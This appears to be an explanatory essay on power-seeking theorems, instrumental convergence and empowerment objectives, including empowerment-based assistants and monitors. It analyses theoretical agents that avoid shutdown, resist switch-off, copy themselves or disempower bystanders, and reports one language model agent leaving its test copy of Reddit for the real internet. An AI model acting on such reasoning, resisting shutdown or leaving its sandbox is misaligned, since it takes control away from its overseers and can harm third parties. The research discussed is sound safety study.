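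Shutdown usually corresponds to a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying active leaves many patterns open, so optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in this sense. For the same reason, they tend not to break a vase straight away, since nobody can unbreak it. They do this to keep their options open, not because they value the vase. Turner and colleagues also prove that a patient agent has almost the same POWER in any two states if it can move from either one to the other in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that maximised POWER would therefore be nearly indifferent to any harm it could undo in one step.

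They have a similar result for any discount factor, but its conditions are harder to satisfy, because everything the agent could do after one action must have a relabelled counterpart after the other.

Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. A decision-maker is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if any settings that make it favour A can be permuted so that it favours B. If there are n ways to do this for every such setting, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, because the utility of death can be swapped with that of the cherry or the apple. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can move down or take any of four other actions. An agent that greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable in four ways, so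 at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other actions as favour moving down.

Retargetability is a weak requirement. An agent that always chooses death fails it, but an agent that picks an outcome at random satisfies it, and so does one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. The theorem therefore applies widely, but the tendency to stay alive need not depend on rationality. A random chooser tends to stay alive because more of the outcomes involve being alive.

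In the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner withdraws part of an early version of these results because one link it drew between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological", with both sides depending on the same variable. The published theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and the paper cautions that they don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. It only conjectures that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

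Turner and Tadepalli add that rewards shape an AI system during training, and that the trained system may not aim at reward. Turner has since said he was wrong to dismiss a critic who thought reasoning about optimal policies was misguided. That weakens the theorems as predictions about AI systems, but it matters less here because the question is about optimal policies.

### What the goals are about

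In the left-right example, a goal assigned rewards to final states. That was a choice, and it determined the answer.

Suppose the agent has two buttons on each side. Each button on the right leads to a different final state, while both buttons on the left lead to the same one. If goals concern only final states, the agent still prefers the right. If goals instead concern whole histories, "went left and pressed the red button" and "went left and pressed the blue button" each get their own independent reward. Each side then has two histories, so the agent no longer prefers the right. If the left has ten buttons, all leading to the same final state, and the right still has two, the agent should go left.

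| What a goal rewards | Average best value, left | Average best value, right | Share of goals for which right is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Whole histories, two buttons on each side | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Whole histories, ten buttons on the left and two on the right | 10/11 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Few people would say that an agent gains power from having ten buttons that all do the same thing. But a goal can be about how something came to pass, as Hubin's example of the man who wanted his brother's respect shows. A designer therefore can't dismiss goals about histories as confused and has to decide how much weight to give them.

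In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow defines goals over histories. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia whose randomly picked desires assign a number to each complete way the world could go, including her own actions. He assumes that every world has the same expected number, that each number is as likely to be above the average by a given amount as below it by that amount, and that the numbers are independent of one another. He proves that in any single decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, even if A makes her rich and B doesn't.

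Random desires still produce some biases. When Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its value is the number randomly assigned to that world, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to any of a hundred worlds is worth an average of their numbers, which will usually be close to the middle, so it is less likely to be the best option. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances that she chooses each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology leaves less to chance, and he suspects that improving one's own mind leaves more to chance.

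Sia is also more likely to keep her present desires in some simple decisions. Suppose she can choose between a and b if she keeps them, but will certainly end up with a if she changes them. Keeping her desires can then lead to two possible worlds, and changing them to only one. If each world is equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times out of three, by the same arithmetic as in the left-right example. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to protect their goals.

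Finally, Sia is biased towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow's example of Russian roulette shows how this differs from seeking power. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leaves more decisions ahead, so, other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play. An agent that maximised its average best value over random histories would be reckless with its life if surviving danger brought more decisions.

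Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, though he finds some truth in it. His argument assumes that an agent could care independently about every difference between histories. That seems too permissive, because hardly any goal that a person or machine actually has gives the colour of a button as much weight as whether a patient lives. But the argument is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know nothing about an agent's desires and still predicts that it will seek resources.

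Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Gallow with a definition of power that doesn't depend on counting outcomes. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes available from the other, and others too. Tarsney also uses randomly generated goals, but he assumes less about them than Gallow does: no outcome has an advantage over any other, no range of goals is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands its options in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even take some risk to reach it.

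This definition is strict, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney therefore tries a looser definition that lets someone relabel the outcomes before comparing two positions, much as Turner and colleagues do, but the result is weaker. Suppose there are three outcomes.

- Going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of getting them.
- Going down gives a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

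If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, going down offers more than going up. But agents that prefer the first outcome to the second should go up, and those that prefer the second should go down, so random agents split evenly. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average best value is still slightly higher for going down, about 0.53 against 0.50. An agent that maximised the average would therefore go down every time, though going down is better for only half the goals on its list.

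Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a limited sense. We often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, but the prediction that it will seek power is stronger if it has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible, since an agent with that much power could bring about almost anything it could have brought about from a weaker position.

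However, his reply does not settle the dispute about histories. To show that survival gives an agent more power than death, he supposes that a surviving agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. But if goals can distinguish a world where the agent sat idle from one where it was gone, those are different outcomes, and neither survival nor death allows every outcome that the other allows.

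POWER avoids Tarsney's problem of options that can't be ranked, because it gives every state a number. But it can do that only once somebody has chosen the goal distribution.

### Which goals, and how likely?

In the example with final states, suppose that nine tenths of the weight goes to a goal that gives the left-hand state a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the remaining tenth goes to the same even spread of goals as before. Going left has an average best value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95, and going right has 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.07. Turner and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case. If the only goal on the list is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the highest possible POWER.

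The theorems don't remove this dependence. They count shuffled versions of a goal distribution and weight each one equally. A designer who writes an objective chooses one version and may have good reasons for choosing an unusual one. If she draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, shuffling makes no difference and the results apply directly to her agent. But that is also a particular goal distribution, and the agent's behaviour under it depends on how finely she divides the world into states.

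In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives an example of how strange the behaviour can be. He adds a region named Dreamland to the environment that Turner and colleagues use. Dreamland has many states, each corresponding to something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there.

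Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who predicts from the theorems that AI systems will resist being shut down. If they accept the result, engineers can make the systems safe by giving them a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, they give up counting outcomes, and so lose the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

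For a prediction about ordinary agents, the second answer is better. An agent that wants to cure a patient has no use for a thousand ways of counting sheep. But an agent whose actual objective is POWER, with an independent spread of rewards over all states, can't use that answer. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent can stay in any of them, the best of the nine rewards averages 9/10, compared with 2/3 for going right. By its own standards, the agent should enter Dreamland. To prevent this, the designer has to give the sheep-counting states nearly the same reward under every goal, which means using her own values to judge that the differences between them are unimportant.

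Thorstad also objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but he maximises the values he has, and he didn't come to have them by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the bad options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept part of this in footnotes and caveats, where they say that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers try to specify good rewards. They also say that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't make bad kinds of power-seeking optimal.

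Thorstad (2024) made a related complaint in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argued that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make, and that a theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. He also argued that the theorems are about agents with little moral understanding or motivation, so they don't show how a more moral agent would act.

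These objections are strong against inferring "this AI will seek power" from "most goals favour power". They are weaker against the proposal to use average success as an objective, because an agent with that objective would include the rearranged goals in its average.

An agent that maximises POWER would still differ from an agent with any one of those goals, because it has no further purpose for which it would give up power. Thorstad points out that having power in Turner's sense just means being well placed to reach one's goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. A person who values power for such a purpose will give some of it up when the purpose requires it.

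### Preparing forever

The average best value describes an agent that is about to learn its goal. But an agent whose whole objective is POWER never learns its goal and remains permanently waiting for one.

In a game that Gallow uses for another purpose, an agent can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes, a to e, and a goal assigns each of them an independent reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that knows its goal takes the best prize when it comes up, and scores 5/6 on average. For an agent that maximises POWER, taking a leaves one possible result, worth 1/2 on average, while waiting leaves four, and the best of the four is worth 4/5 on average, so it waits. Waiting is worth 3/4 on the second day and 2/3 on the third, so it keeps waiting. By the fourth day only d and e are left, and it has no reason to prefer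 either. It ends up with a prize worth 1/2 on average, the same as if it had taken a on the first day. If there were always another prize to come, it would never take one.

Resources make the problem worse because they can grow. Suppose an agent can double its resources at every step by leaving them invested, and how well it achieves any goal depends on how much it spends. Its POWER then rises for as long as it spends nothing, while its success at every goal on the list stays at zero. This resembles the confusion of reward with value that Marklund and colleagues studied, except that here the agent is following the objective its designer wrote, with no error introduced in training.

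Ordinary goal-directed agents don't have this problem. Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, describes a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent wants certain regions of the universe to be in certain states. It takes resources from regions it doesn't care about whenever they are more useful to it than what it uses up to extract them. This may be very bad for anyone who lives there, but the agent gathers resources to change the regions it does care about. As Thorstad explains, the model also has a last time step, so the agent has a reason to use what it has saved.

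A designer could remove the problem by fixing a date on which the agent will learn its goal. The agent would prepare until then and pursue the goal afterwards. The best preparation would depend on the time available: with a day, the agent might fetch some common medicines, while with a century it might first build mines and laboratories. But from that date on, it is an ordinary agent with an ordinary terminal goal, so its interest in means was temporary and depended on its receiving that goal.

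The designer could also give the agent a series of goals, one after another. The agent would then have to balance spending resources on the present goal against saving them for later ones, much like a good employee or a person who expects her own wishes to change. This seems the most sensible version of the proposal, but the right balance depends on how often the goals change and which are likely to come next. An agent that expects half of its goals to be requests to poison someone will keep a supply of poison. If the goals are the requests that people will actually make, an agent that scores well will be useful to people because the designer put their goals on the list.

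Average success over many goals can serve as an objective if the designer chooses the goal distribution, decides what the goals are about, and specifies when the agent learns them. Changing any of these choices can completely change the optimal policy. Depending on these choices, an optimal agent might be a doctor, count sheep, or wait for a prize that it never takes. Someone who wanted to avoid choosing a goal distribution could try to measure an agent's control over the future directly, using a quantity called empowerment.

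## Can the goal be written as control over the future, with no other goals mentioned?

Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In the 2005 conference paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggested that all three are useful because they give the agent more control over what it will later perceive. They proposed measuring that control directly and called the measure empowerment. Its formula contains no rewards or list of goals, so an agent that maximised it would seem not to need the goal distribution that POWER depends on.

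### Control measured in bits

The formula comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication lines. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one item among eight equally likely ones takes three such questions, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the possibilities have different probabilities p, the uncertainty about which will occur, or entropy, is

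H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possibilities. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, against 1 bit for a fair coin, because heads is usually the right guess.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an action A and a later observation S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

which is the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the action. Suppose a person sets a light switch up or down at random. If the switch works, the mutual information between switch and light is 1 bit. With a broken wire it is 0, and with a loose contact that reverses the result one time in ten it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

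A person who always leaves the switch up also gets 0, even if it works perfectly, because nothing varies. To measure what the person could do, one has to consider every way of choosing between the actions and keep the largest mutual information. Shannon's theory calls this maximum the capacity of a channel. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observation as the message received. Empowerment over n steps is then

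E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

where S is the observation after n actions, and "max" picks the best probabilities for the possible sequences of actions.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows why empowerment is defined as a maximum, using an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent chooses uniformly at random, the mutual information between its actions and their effects is only about 0.08 bits, as though it had almost no choice. If it picks the odd action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which correctly reflects two options. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

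The random choosing is only a way to measure empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that the agent calculates how its actions could affect the world without carrying them out. In the version that *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses for comparison, the agent computes the empowerment of each state it could reach with its next action, then moves to the state with the highest empowerment.

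### Leaving the corner

Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and observes which cell it is in. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it was. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but many end in the same cell. For example, north then east leads to the same cell as east then north.

| Cells between the agent and the two nearest walls | Cells within reach in two steps | Empowerment |
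|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (the corner) | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 1 and 0 | 8 | 3.00 bits |
| 1 and 1 | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| 2 and 1 | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| 2 and 2, or more (the open) | 13 | 3.70 bits |

An agent that starts in the corner passes through the positions in this table in order and is in the open after four moves. In a large room it then has no preference between cells until it comes near another wall. In a five-by-five room only the centre has 13 cells within reach, so the agent goes there and stays.

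Standing in the open makes sense for an animal that may have to run in any direction. Klyubin and colleagues summarise their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." But an agent whose only objective is empowerment has no other goals to weigh, so it will stand in the centre of the room forever. Similarly, an agent that maximises POWER will keep preparing for a goal it is never given.

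### What the designer still has to choose

The grid example assumed that the agent looks two steps ahead and observes its exact cell. Changing either assumption can reverse its choice. Suppose it must choose between being locked in at the centre of a three-by-three closet and being locked in at the middle of a long corridor, one cell wide, that runs from east to west.

| Steps ahead | What the sensor reports | Closet | Corridor | The agent chooses |
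|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exact cell | 9 results, 3.17 bits | 5 results, 2.32 bits | Closet |
| 2 | East–west position only | 3 results, 1.58 bits | 5 results, 2.32 bits | Corridor |
| 5 | Exact cell | 9 results, 3.17 bits | 11 results, 3.46 bits | Corridor |

In the second row, the agent can still walk north and south in the closet, but it can't perceive the difference, so those moves add nothing to its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which counts as one action if the agent observes only the page and as two if it also feels its hands move.

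More recent work makes the choice of sensor explicit. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a sensor selects which parts of the future state the agent "seeks to control". Choosing the sensor is close to giving the agent a goal. If a designer connects it to a patient's pulse, the agent will place itself where it can affect the pulse, but with no preference for steadying it over stopping it. The sensor's precision also matters, because an agent that can distinguish millimetres has far more outcomes to count than one that can only distinguish rooms. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment relative to a horizon and a convention about resolution.

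The designer also has to decide where the agent ends and the world begins. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent can raise its empowerment either by moving somewhere better or by changing its own sensors and limbs. They used simulated evolution to find the sensors that gave an agent on a grid the most empowerment. Near a source of signals, the best sensors indicated roughly where the agent was relative to the source, and farther away they indicated only the direction. These sensors seem sensibly adapted, but the researchers also observe that a creature in total darkness would keep its eyes if it could produce a flash that it could see, even if the flash was useless.

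An agent free to rebuild itself could exploit this. With a panel of twenty lamps that it could watch and set as it liked, it would get 20 bits in a single step, far more than from walking around. If its memory counted as an observation, which the definition permits, it could get as many bits by thinking of a number and remembering it.

Copies raise a similar question. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), the AI researcher says that an AI might split itself among many computers and robots, and would then be hard to identify as a single entity. Suppose the agent on the grid controls a second robot in another room. If both robots are part of the agent, it can reach 13 × 13 = 169 combinations of cells in two steps and has 7.4 bits. If the second robot is a separate agent, the first still has 3.70 bits. So whether the agent has any reason to copy itself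 depends on what counts as part of the agent, which the formula doesn't define.

### Valuing knowledge instead of control

A knowledge-seeking agent would get nothing from the panel of lamps, because it would already know what each switch did. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed such an agent, whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. In its later form, it maximises

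I(environment; observations | actions)

which is the amount by which it expects its observations to reduce its uncertainty about which world it is in. Empowerment measures what the agent's actions reveal about its later observations, and this formula measures what the observations reveal about the world. On a grid that it already knows, a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to leave the corner.

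Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent was rewarded for unpredictable observations, and worked only in worlds without chance. It would collect 1 bit from every toss of a fair coin, forever. In the MIRI interview, Orseau says it might stare at a detuned television forever. The version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gains nothing from tossing a coin it knows to be fair, because the tosses don't change its beliefs about the world. But if it knows only that a coin has either two heads or two tails, it gains 1 bit from the first toss and nothing from later ones.

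An optimal agent of this kind would run whichever experiments it expected to teach it most. It would avoid traps it couldn't escape, because it could learn nothing more inside one, and it would come to predict even the results of actions it never took. It would also have no reason to deceive itself. Orseau argues that an agent can fake a reward by tampering with its inputs but can't fake knowledge, because inputs it made up would teach it nothing new. In his view, this unites two skills that philosophers usually separate, forming accurate beliefs and choosing effective actions.

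The agent's priorities would still be strange. Suppose it has seen so many patients take penicillin that it knows their chances of survival exactly, but has no idea what happens to patients who don't take it. It would withhold the drug to find out. Once it knew both survival rates, it would have no preference about whether the next patient lived. In a world it understood completely, every policy would be equally good, as in the pharmacy example without rewards.

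*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for demonstrating theoretical agents, lists as an advantage that knowledge is an objective quantity, "up to a choice of model class and prior". The designer therefore has to choose which worlds the agent considers possible and how likely each is at the start. Specifying weighted worlds instead of weighted goals is an improvement, because evidence can correct beliefs about which world is real, but knowledge is only one of the means to an agent's ends.

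### Do people explore this way?

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people behave as if they valued empowerment. It used data from 29,493 players, who made about 4.7 million attempts in the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations of the game's 720 elements produce anything, and players get no reward except the new elements.

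"Empowerment" here means the number of other elements that an element can help to make, rather than channel capacity. It is 83 for "human" and 1 for "alien". Since players don't know these numbers, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks on word meanings and some of the game's recipes to estimate what players might expect. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one that the same player could have tried.

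Empowerment predicted players' choices with a coefficient of 0.38. A preference for elements the player had used less often, a simple form of exploration, had a coefficient of 0.22. Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements, but recent successes in themselves made them more likely to stop.

In another experiment, 97 people played a simplified version of the game and 98 played the same version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first group and −0.05 in the second. So the players seem to have used their knowledge of the world, for example that humans make many things and that a nonsense object might make anything.

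The evidence that players preferred empowerment, and not just success, is weaker. The two are correlated because a combination that fails can't be empowering. When Brändle and colleagues compared only pairs of combinations that had both succeeded or both failed, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08, which is still clearly above zero in so large a sample. Players also strongly preferred elements they had just used, partly because elements stayed on the playing area after a failed combination.

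Even a strong effect would not show that people value options for their own sake. Someone who wanted a large collection would also make "human" before "alien", because it leads to 83 more elements. Players can do little with their elements except make others, so the game can't show whether they like the means themselves or what the means lead to.

### Estimating empowerment in language models

Nobody can list all the states an AI agent might reach when it browses websites or uses software tools. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained neural networks to estimate the mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later observed. They used the actions the agent actually chose, without taking the maximum. This quantity, called effective empowerment, measures the agent's skill as well as its situation, because options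 the agent never notices don't increase it.

In a small grid game, agents that could reason in writing before acting scored 0.19 bits, and agents that couldn't scored 0.01. On WebArena, a test that uses copies of real kinds of website, scores tracked task performance closely in three of four areas, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. In a test where an agent had to find a username and password, its score rose sharply when the agent typed valid ones. Song and colleagues suggest that monitors could use such jumps to detect when an AI gains access nobody intended it to have.

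Empowerment had no clear relation to success in the fourth area, online shopping, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. On a copy of Reddit, one model, Qwen2.5, had a high empowerment score while failing its tasks, partly because it left the copy and browsed the real internet in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test, weaker models invented many kinds of invalid command and received many kinds of error message, which raised their scores for the same reason that an agent with a panel of lamps would score well.

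An optimal agent with one fixed goal can have zero effective empowerment, because it can take the same action every time it is in a given state, and its actions then carry no information beyond the state itself. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, so the actions varied. Their measure therefore works as a test of ability across goals, but an agent trained to maximise it would have a reason to vary its actions even when one action was best.

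### Empowering someone else

The same empowerment formula can make a robot act in opposite ways, depending on whose empowerment it maximises. In this example, a robot and a person are in the five-by-five room, and only one of them can occupy a cell at a time. If the robot maximises its own empowerment and can move the person, it takes the centre and puts the person in a corner. The robot can then reach 13 cells within two steps, and the person can reach 6. If the robot maximises the person's empowerment, it leaves the centre to the person and goes to the corner itself, so the person can reach 13 cells and the robot 6.

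Like Omohundro's chess robot, a robot that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A robot that maximises a person's empowerment has some reason to leave the switch working, since pressing it is one of the person's options. But it may also have a reason to resist shutdown, if it expects the person to have fewer options without its help. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent.

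Their own aim was to train assistants that help programmers without guessing what the programmers want. They took programs already written by another language model, which stood in for a human, and used a model to find the longest predictable continuation at each point. They trained the assistant to suggest that text and then stop. Writing predictable text gives a person little control over the result, so the person reaches a real decision sooner if the assistant writes it.

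In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2%. The study was small and used only two programming problems. The method also relies on a rough upper bound for empowerment, so it can identify text that gives the writer little control but can't establish that the next decision is important.

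Helping one person can leave others worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in 400 randomly generated grids with movable boxes. The grids were split into four groups, each giving the assistant different powers. The assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 56% of the grids, depending on its powers. In some cases it didn't move a box that had trapped the bystander in a corner, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

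When the assistant could freeze the bystander, one that tried to infer and serve the user's goal did more harm than the empowering assistant, reducing the bystander's empowerment in 96% of grids compared with 27%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the empowering assistant did less harm because it calculated the user's options assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to prevent that movement. When they trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander often gained and never lost significantly in the cases they had found harmful, but the user reached fewer goals. That sum weighted both people equally, and there is no neutral way to choose the weights.

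A person can end up with a great deal of useless control even when no one else is involved. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps.

- A board has seven switches that have no bearing on any of the person's four possible goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
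- A helpful interface lets the person reach any of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment offers the board, and the person reaches no goal. These figures count whole histories, as in the example of the ten buttons. Counting only final states does not help, because the board still scores higher, at 6 bits to 2.3.

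Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid this result by measuring power through goals. For each goal a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to achieve it if they tried. The helpful interface then gets a perfect score and the board gets zero. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations and combines people's power in a way meant to be fair. But the approach requires a list of goals that people might have, and empowerment was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

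### Cannell's proposal

Jacob Cannell argues in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI could serve humanity without knowing much about what humans value. He writes that people would probably like more health, wealth and power, at least as options, whatever their values are. His argument relies on instrumental convergence, which he expects to be stronger the further ahead a person plans. An AI that increased people's empowerment would therefore advance almost any long-term goal they had, and they could decide for themselves how to use their added power.

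Cannell also thinks empowerment explains much of human motivation. He uses it to explain the drives for power, knowledge and status, as well as curiosity and even fun. He treats sexual attraction as the main exception, since creatures that sought only empowerment would never mate.

Readers objected that people often want things that reduce their options. A woman who pays $100 for a good dinner has less money afterwards and no new abilities, so an AI that aimed only to empower her would always have her save the money. Cannell accepts this, which is why his title includes the word "almost". He would add a separate model of short-term pleasures, which he expects to be much easier to build than a model of everything people want in the long run. But many things people care about are neither brief pleasures nor sources of further options. Parents who raise a disabled child, or a monk who takes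 a vow of silence, give up options for decades and may not regret it.

Another objection is that people make mistakes, and a more powerful person can make worse ones. Cannell mostly agrees, and accepts this as a consequence of not having an AI decide what is good for people. The harm could be severe if the person is Kant's poisoner. A proposal to empower humanity also has to specify how to weigh the poisoner's options against those of his victims. Yang and colleagues faced the same problem with a user and a bystander.

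Some readers worried that an AI might leave people with no challenges, or that training might produce a system that only appeared to have the intended objective. The second worry applies to any objective, not just this one.

The claim about human motives has a different weakness. People might do something that increases their power because they have an innate drive to do it, because it has worked for them before, or because they reason that it will be useful. Only the last two follow from skill at reaching goals. If people sought status only because it is useful for many ends, it would be odd that some care about it far more than others, and that the difference is partly genetic. An agent that valued status only as a means would lose interest in it once it stopped being useful, but many people don't.

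## Which human values would an optimal agent share?

A person who wants status for its own sake and an optimal agent that wants it only as a means might both spend years pursuing the same promotions. Whether they share a value depends on whether wanting the same thing for different reasons counts as sharing one.

### What resemblance could mean

Two agents can be alike in what they do, in what they want as a means, or in what they want for its own sake. Suppose Ana fetches penicillin for her sister because she loves her, while her neighbour Ben fetches it because the sister owes him $1,000 and can repay him only if she lives. If each counts success as 1 and failure as 0, the pharmacy table applies to both, and the optimal policy is to fetch the drug and give it to the sister. They also share the instrumental goals of having the car keys, enough petrol and a safe journey.

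Then the sister's employer pays off her debt. Ben turns the car round because her recovery no longer affects his money, while Ana would drive on. Until then, they had behaved identically and had the same instrumental goals, although Ben had never cared whether the sister lived.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, so at most it can show that an optimal agent would pursue some of the things people value as a means to its own goals. That may be enough while circumstances stay the same. But a very capable agent can change its circumstances, for example by finding an easier way to get what it had needed people for.

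### Testing the values one at a time

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. His list, reproduced in the article *complexity of value*, includes life, health, knowledge, power, security, beauty, love, self-expression, adventure and novelty. Life, knowledge and power would help with almost any goal. Beauty and love would be less obviously useful to a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

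Self-preservation is the strongest candidate for a human value that an optimal agent would share. Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain environments, optimal agents avoid shutdown for most reward functions. But the agent would care about its survival only if nothing else could do its work as well, whereas few people would accept death in exchange for a more productive successor. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a million paperclips, and its owner offers to replace it with a machine that has the same goal and will make two million. The agent should agree, and should help with the replacement if that saves time.

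Curiosity is useful because an agent that doesn't know everything has to choose between the best method it knows and others that might be better. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, describe this as a choice that any adaptive organism faces. An agent can make the choice by arithmetic. Suppose the usual drug for a disease cures 60% of patients, and a new one has a 1/4 chance of curing everybody and a 3/4 chance of curing nobody. One trial will show which. If there are N patients to treat, the expected number of cures is

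- 0.6N, if everyone gets the usual drug;
- 0.25 + 0.7(N − 1), if the first patient gets the new drug and the rest get whichever drug is better.

(The 0.7 is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.6.) Trying the new drug is better only if at least five patients are left. With four left, the agent will never find out whether the new drug works, and it places no value on knowing this for its own sake.

People usually investigate because they feel curious. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that people also enjoy following their curiosity, approve of enjoying it, and value knowledge for its own sake. In their view, these attitudes are separate features of the human brain, and only investigating is useful to every mind. The essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* likewise objects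 to inferring that an AI will be curious because it needs what investigation provides.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, showed that a trained system can explore without any reward for exploring. Their agent repeatedly chose one of three slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. The chances stayed fixed for 30 rounds on average before changing. On a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means knowing the best arm from the start, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for a standard method that has exploration built in. When the chances changed after every round, so that nothing the agent learned was useful later, its score fell to 0.04. Its score also fell to about zero when it could remember very little.

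The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares, with two reservations. The agent learned from records of random choices, so its designers had already done some exploring for it. It also explored the slot machines just as well when its training ignored all future rounds. Rentschler and Roberts think it had learned to choose somewhat randomly while it was uncertain, which makes it explore without calculating what the information is worth. But in a maze-like task, where exploring took several steps, ignoring future rounds lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

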